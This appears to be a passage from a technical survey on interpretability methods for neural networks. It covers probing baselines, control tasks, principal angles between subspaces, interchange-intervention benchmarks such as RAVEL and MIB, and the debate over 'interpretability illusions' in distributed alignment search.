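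The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already in the vectors for individual words, and random layers pass it on. In Pythia-160M, latitude and longitude could be predicted from the vectors for place names with an R² of about 0.45 before the first layer and about 0.38 after random layers. The trained network did significantly better than the random one only in its later layers. Comparing a network with an untrained baseline therefore measures only what training added to the representation, not whether the feature is there.

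#### Control tasks

A classifier can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and training the classifier on these labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, they obtained the following results:

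| Classifier | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The nonlinear classifier's extra 0.1 points could easily come from memorising words. The rank-10 classifier is more relevant to finding small subspaces. Ten dimensions are nearly enough to distinguish 45 parts of speech, and restricting the classifier to so few dimensions makes memorising harder.

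Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The first layer was slightly more accurate than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

Accuracy on a control task depends partly on how easily the activation reveals the word. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the classifier could learn the random labels, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows that control accuracy drops substantially on a network with random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also argues that the control task is unlike language, because it would make "love" always a noun or always a verb. Selectivity is still useful for comparing classifiers on the same activations, but it doesn't measure memorisation alone.

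#### New values of the feature

The HuBERT speakers show that testing on new inputs is not enough when a feature has many possible values. The test should also include values that were not used to fit the subspace. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) does this for features such as animals by leaving out either a whole category, such as all mammals, or individual animals from every category. However, it scores the results by steering. Leaving out a category is the harder test, because the remaining animals may not vary in the directions that distinguish mammals.

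### Comparing two subspaces

Principal angles measure how closely the subspaces found by two methods match, which retention and leakage can't show. Comparing the columns of U₁ and U₂ doesn't show it either, because each basis is arbitrary. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to k angles. *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) notes that the angles are unique even when the vectors that form them are not. The cosines of the angles are the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂.

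The plane from the first example, with basis vectors (1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, 1, −2)/3, can be compared with the plane of the first two neurons. The product U₁ᵀU₂ has rows (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3), and its singular values are 1 and 1/3. The principal angles are therefore 0° and 70.5°. The planes share the line along (1, 1, 0) but otherwise point in quite different directions.

Any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line, so the shared line here is not evidence that the planes are related. The squared cosines add up to tr(P₁P₂), the overlap used earlier for the Llama texts. For random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the expected average of the squared cosines is k/d. In this example the average is (1 + 1/9)/2 = 0.56, below the 0.67 expected by chance.

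The smallest angle needs its own baseline because it is the best match out of many. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (Aubrun, 2021) derives the distribution of the angles for high dimensions. If two random k-dimensional subspaces lie in a d-dimensional space, and r = k/d is at most 1/2, the squared cosines range from 0 to about 4r(1 − r). For two 40-dimensional subspaces of HuBERT's activations, the average squared cosine is 0.05, but the largest cosine is about 0.44, an angle of 64°. At r = 1/2, the angles are spread evenly between 0° and 90°. When r is above 1/2, the subspaces must intersect, so two 500-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional activation space share at least 232 dimensions. For small k and d, *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) gives the exact distribution, though drawing a few hundred random pairs is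 usually easier.

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) used these comparisons on small transformers that learned addition modulo 113 in two invented languages with no tokens in common. For each language, they averaged the 128-dimensional activations for every answer and kept the top eight directions. The mean cosine between the two languages' subspaces was 0.944, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces and 0.216 for the same language in two separately trained transformers. The last figure is about what one would expect if each network's axes are arbitrary, so a large angle between subspaces from different networks doesn't show that the networks represent a feature differently.

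Even when the subspaces for two languages overlap almost perfectly, the averages inside them can be arranged differently. Within one transformer, the averages for the same number in the two languages had a cosine of only 0.015. A classifier trained on one language could therefore fail on the other, even though both use almost the same eight dimensions. When Riemenschneider and Frank also trained the transformers to pick the larger of two numbers, this cosine rose to 0.843, while the overlap of the subspaces barely changed (0.924).

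## Does the network use the subspace?

Researchers test whether the network uses the subspace by changing the activation's projection onto it in three main ways. Ablation deletes the projection or replaces it with its average, steering sets it to a value the researcher chooses, and swapping replaces it with the projection from another input.

These interventions can lead to different conclusions about the same subspace. In the French and English example, the coordinate x along u₂ is 3 for the French text and −3 for the English text. The table lists functions of x that the next layer might compute, and the last three columns give the output for the French text after each intervention.

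| Next layer computes | French | English | Ablation (x = 0) | Steering (x = 10) | Swap (x = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | −3 | 0 | 10 | −3 |
| x² | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100 | 9 |
| max(x − 5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Only the first network responds to the language. Ablation also changes the second network's output, because neither text has a coordinate of zero. Steering changes the output of all three, because 10 is far outside the normal range. The swap changes only the first network's output, which becomes exactly its output for the English text. A swap tests a more specific prediction than ablation or steering, but ablation is still useful for measuring how much performance depends on the subspace's contents, and steering is still useful for controlling a model.

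If a subspace contains only the language, swapping it should also leave the topic unchanged. Swapping the whole activation would change the output from the French one to the English one too, along with everything else about the text.

### Changing one fact and keeping the others

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL to measure both halves. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four attributes for each type. The 3,552 cities, for example, have a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. For an attribute A, the two scores are:

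- Cause(A), the share of prompts about A for which the swap produces the source entity's value.
- Iso(A), the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer remains the base entity's value, averaged over those attributes.

If the base is Paris and the source is Tokyo, swapping the subspace for continent should change the answer about the continent from Europe to Asia. The answer about the language should still be French. The overall score is

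Disentangle(A) = ½[Cause(A) + Iso(A)].

An empty subspace scores about 50% by this definition. It changes nothing, so Iso is 100% on prompts the model answers correctly, while Cause is 0% whenever the two entities have different values of A.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B at the last token of each entity's name and reported results for the best layer. One version of the test used new entities, and the other used new prompts. The adversarial classifier in the table searches for a subspace whose removal makes the attribute hard to predict. The neuron mask, trained on swaps, selects whole neurons.

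| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial classifier | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neuron mask | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Neuron mask, both objectives | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS, both objectives | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Most of these results are poor compared with the 50% that an empty subspace scores. Ordinary DAS optimises only the Cause score, so it can include directions that change other facts. The subspace it found for continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso for every method.

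The last two rows come from adding a penalty for changing other attributes:

L = L_Cause(A) + average of L_Iso(A*) over the other attributes A*.

With this loss, DAS separated most attributes of cities using about 4% of the activation's dimensions. It could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five methods trained with labels or swaps had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the cause lies in the model rather than in any one method. Some entanglement of country and language would also make sense, since moving a city to another country usually changes its language.

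### A benchmark for locating variables

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included part of RAVEL in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Half of MIB evaluates methods for finding the connections that a network needs for a task. The other half evaluates methods for finding the part of an activation that contains a given variable, using interchange intervention accuracy in most tasks. Its tasks are facts about cities, two-digit addition, multiple-choice questions about colours, school science questions from the ARC dataset, and choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Researchers can submit methods to a public leaderboard, which evaluates them on a private test set.

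The choice of input pairs determines which variables a swap can distinguish. In the multiple-choice tasks, the model might first find the position of the correct answer and then look up its letter. Suppose the base question has options A to D and the correct answer comes fourth, while the source has options P to S and the correct answer comes second. Swapping the position should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base question, while swapping the letter should make it answer Q. If both questions used the letters A to D, either swap would give B, so the answer wouldn't show whether the position or the letter had been swapped.

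The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets. For neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoders, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to choose which features to swap.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter (ARC) | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
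| Answer position (ARC) | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every row, as expected, since it is the only method that learns its directions from the hypothesis. Sparse autoencoders were generally no better than neurons. The 99% for the answer letter is not very impressive, because copying the whole activation reaches 100%. At some layer the activation already contains the finished answer, so the swap can work without isolating anything. The answer position is a better test, and there the best DAS subspace beats the whole activation by 12 points. For the city facts, half of the prompts ask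 about a different attribute, so making no swap would again score about 50%.

The benchmark provides only weak evidence of a carry variable in Llama and none in Gemma-2-2B, where accuracy was at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may lack this variable or represent it nonlinearly, which is consistent with the failure to find a carry variable in Olmo. Shafran and colleagues later used the same benchmark to test their mixtures of factor analysers.

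### How an unused direction can pass

A successful swap doesn't prove that the network uses the subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can pass the test by combining two parts, neither of which transmits the feature on ordinary inputs. The disconnected part varies with the feature but has no effect on later layers, while the dormant part could affect the output but doesn't vary with the feature.

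Suppose a feature c is +1 or −1, and a component has two neurons with h₁ = c and h₂ = 0 on every input. The next layer reads only h₂, so the component's output is always 0. The table shows what happens when we swap activations from an input with c = +1 into one with c = −1.

| What is swapped | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First neuron | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second neuron | (−1, 0) | 0 |
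| Both neurons | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Along (1, 1)/√2, the base has the coordinate −1/√2 and the source has 1/√2, so the swap adds √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the base activation. The difference comes entirely from h₁, but adding it along the diagonal also raises h₂, which the next layer uses. Swapping in the other direction lowers h₂ by 1, so the swaps make the output depend on a feature that did not affect it before.

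For a direction (cos θ, sin θ), the swap changes h₂ by sin θ cos θ times the difference in h₁. The change is largest at 45°, where it equals half that difference. DAS rewards this mixture, though not the disconnected direction alone.

Such a swap can even override the path that the network actually uses. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network that turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and computes 2h₂ + h₃, so the third neuron transmits the signal and the output is always x. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though the third neuron still contains 1.

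### The evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and ends with a phrase like "John gave something to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this information to copy the other name.

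The MLP of layer 8, which processes each token separately, lies between these heads and appeared to contribute little to the task. Its 3,072 neurons feed into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations are disconnected directions that can't affect anything later.

They used DAS to train one direction in these neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They then split each direction into a part that later computations can read and a part that they can't. For the residual stream, "readable" means readable by the three main heads that copy the name, because no direction there is invisible to all later components. The logit reduction in the table is

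1 − (logit difference after the swap)/(logit difference before it),

where the difference is between the correct name and the other one. At 100%, the model on average no longer prefers the correct name.

| What is swapped | Logit reduction | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its unreadable part | 0% | 0.0% |
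| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unreadable part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Like the diagonal in the two-neuron example, the MLP direction has little effect unless both parts are present, and swapping the whole MLP does not reproduce that effect. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect without the unreadable part. Its cosine with the direction to which the copying heads are most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

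Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test prompts used different names, objects, places and sentence templates. The choice of a single dimension doesn't explain it either, since subspaces of 100 dimensions showed the same effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

They expect such directions to exist in most MLPs between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. The MLP's neurons receive the feature from the residual stream, so some disconnected direction will usually track it. The output weights can produce almost any vector in the residual stream, so some other direction can write the feature.

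In a second experiment, on facts in GPT-2 XL, swapping a trained direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but removing the direction's unreadable part or swapping the whole MLP activation eliminated the effect. This may also explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing one MLP's weights even in layers where the model doesn't seem to store it. In the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect appears to be strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

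### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such results interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard the results as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They argue that activations from real inputs will generally vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation can have a part that those layers don't read.

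Their example is the third neuron in the three-neuron network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the true carrier of the signal. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the readable part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this shortened vector to swap activations from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8, only 20% of the full change. By Makelov and colleagues' test, the third neuron would therefore also be an illusion.

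The 20% figure depends on not rescaling the readable part to length one. Makelov and colleagues do rescale it when they swap along its line, and the output is then 5, the full change. But the readable part of the supposedly illusory direction lies along the same line, (0, 2, 1)/√5, so it also gives 5. With or without rescaling, this test can't identify the true carrier in the three-neuron network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions. They rely on the distinction in GPT-2 because a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which they treat as separate components.

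Wu and colleagues also dispute whether the GPT-2 direction passed the test. It switched only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the logit measure can show a large effect when the probabilities have barely changed. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50%. That case is extreme, because the average logit difference in the experiment was about 3.5 before the swap, or odds of 33 to 1. Halving it is a substantial change even if the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with such an effect would be enough to switch the answer.

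The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to make the model return one particular answer. Wu and colleagues are not surprised that training can find such a direction, and they expect it to fail on other facts.

Both sides agree on what the swaps do and that the residual stream is the better place to find the name's position. They disagree about how to describe the MLP. In the two-neuron example, we could say that the component doesn't use c, or that it contains two subspaces, along (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose effects on the output always cancel. Swapping the first adds 1 to h₂, and swapping the second subtracts 1. Makelov and colleagues find exact cancellation implausible as a general account because it would have to occur in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and because the same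 kind of direction exists with random weights. Wu and colleagues see no reason to exclude it, because a network can implement the same function in several ways at once.

Whether the MLP direction is adequate for attributing a context feature depends largely on the purpose. It may be enough for someone who wants to change the output, but it would be misleading in an explanation of how the unedited model chooses a name, because swapping the whole MLP does not show that it contributes to that choice. Geiger, who led the original work on DAS, is an author of both the reply and the conference version, so the dispute is not simply between supporters and opponents of the method.

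### Maps that are too flexible

This dispute concerns linear subspaces. A more general search could replace the orthogonal matrix with any invertible function φ, swap some coordinates of φ(h), and map the result back to activation space with φ⁻¹. This could find features that no linear subspace contains. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that allowing any φ also makes the test trivial, because some φ will align almost any network with almost any algorithm for the same task.

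The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, φ can then work like a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input exactly, so the swapped coordinates can identify the source input and the remaining coordinates can identify the base input. No single input produces this combination, so the inverse function can map it to an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm predicts.

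Trained maps came close to this in practice. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks for φ and tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, again on the task of choosing the right name. The swaps succeeded almost perfectly in randomly initialised models. They also succeeded in the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer φ was nearly perfect at every stage of the language model's training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Orthogonal maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, in line with its performance on the task.

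Flexible maps also erased differences between layers. On the equality task from the first DAS experiments, accuracy no longer dropped in later layers when the map was nonlinear. The conclusion about where the network stores the equalities therefore depends on the assumption that it stores them linearly.

Sutter and colleagues point out that the φ constructed in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting, built with complete knowledge of the network and the inputs. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn φ from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In their experiments, one hypothesis, that the network copies the first object, stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps, apparently because those maps were not powerful enough.

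But the accuracies for random models come from held-out data, so generalisation to similar inputs doesn't solve the problem. This resembles how classifiers can memorise random labels. Restricting φ to orthogonal maps helps but misses nonlinear features. A researcher who uses a more flexible map can train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network to see how much of the accuracy comes from the map itself.

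### Activations that never occur

Researchers often prefer swaps to ablation because the new values come from real inputs. Each part of the activation is then realistic, but the combination may not be. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with activations that fill a disc. If the radius is 5, both (5, 0) and (0, 5) are possible. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (5, 5), which is outside the disc because it is 7.1 from the centre. They prove that some swap of coordinates leaves the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where every combination of values is allowed.

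They also found the problem in trained networks when they compared natural activations with those altered by a mean-difference intervention, a sparse autoencoder and Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural distribution than natural activations were from one another, even when the intervention produced the intended behaviour.

Grant and colleagues don't conclude that these interventions are invalid. If the unnatural part of an activation lies in directions that the next layer ignores, it doesn't change that layer's output. The divergence is then harmless for a claim about the output, though it could still matter for a claim about individual neurons and weights. The divergence is harmful if the unnatural activation triggers a path that ordinary inputs don't use, or changes behaviour in situations that the researcher hasn't tested. In the two-neuron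 example, it is harmful at least for a claim about how the network normally works, because the swap produces (0, 1), while h₂ is 0 on every real input.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training loss that keeps swapped activations close to natural ones. With Boundless DAS in a 7-billion-parameter language model, this term reduced the divergence from natural activations without lowering accuracy. A version that applies only to the causally relevant dimensions improved results on unfamiliar inputs in small synthetic tasks. They present the method as a first step because it discourages all divergence without identifying which kinds are harmful.

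### Checks on a successful swap

The most basic check is to test the swaps on both new values of the feature and new prompts, as RAVEL does. This would rule out a direction that works for only one pair of facts, but not the MLP direction in GPT-2, which worked on new names and templates, or a flexible map on a random network.

Swapping the whole component is the more informative check for an MLP or an attention head. If the two inputs differ only in the feature, this swap transfers every change the feature causes there. A subspace with a much larger effect than the whole component, such as 46.7% against −8%, suggests the subspace swap has created an effect or removed a cancelling one. If the inputs differ in other ways, the comparison is less clear because swapping the whole component also transfers those other differences, which is why it does badly on answer positions in MIB.

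Testing neighbouring layers and components can show whether the result fits a plausible path through the network. Wu and colleagues trained a direction for the name's position at seven kinds of location in every layer of GPT-2. In layer 8, accuracy was 11% in the residual stream before the layer, 48% in the output of its attention heads, and 69% in the residual stream after it. Accuracy was 0% at the MLP's input and output in every layer. This matches the earlier finding that attention heads write the position. In RAVEL, subspaces for a city's country had a high Cause score from about layer 8 of Llama 2, but the Iso score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16. Testing only layer 8 would have made the country seem inseparable from other facts.

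The most direct test is to apply a method to a network with a known mechanism and compare the result with that mechanism. In the two-neuron "and" network, for example, a researcher can read the correct direction from the weights. For the half of MIB that concerns connections, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to choose the right name using a known set of connections. They measured how well each method ranked those connections above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

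The best method scored 0.81. Swapping each connection separately scored only 0.28, although in GPT-2 the same procedure had found connections that reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Similarly, a gradient approximation reproduced GPT-2's behaviour much better with values from another input than with averages, but in the known network it was slightly worse at finding the true connections with those values (0.73, against 0.78 with averages). Mueller and colleagues suggest that swapping connections separately may have scored badly because it was slow, so they used fewer examples, and because it misses effects that depend on several connections at once.
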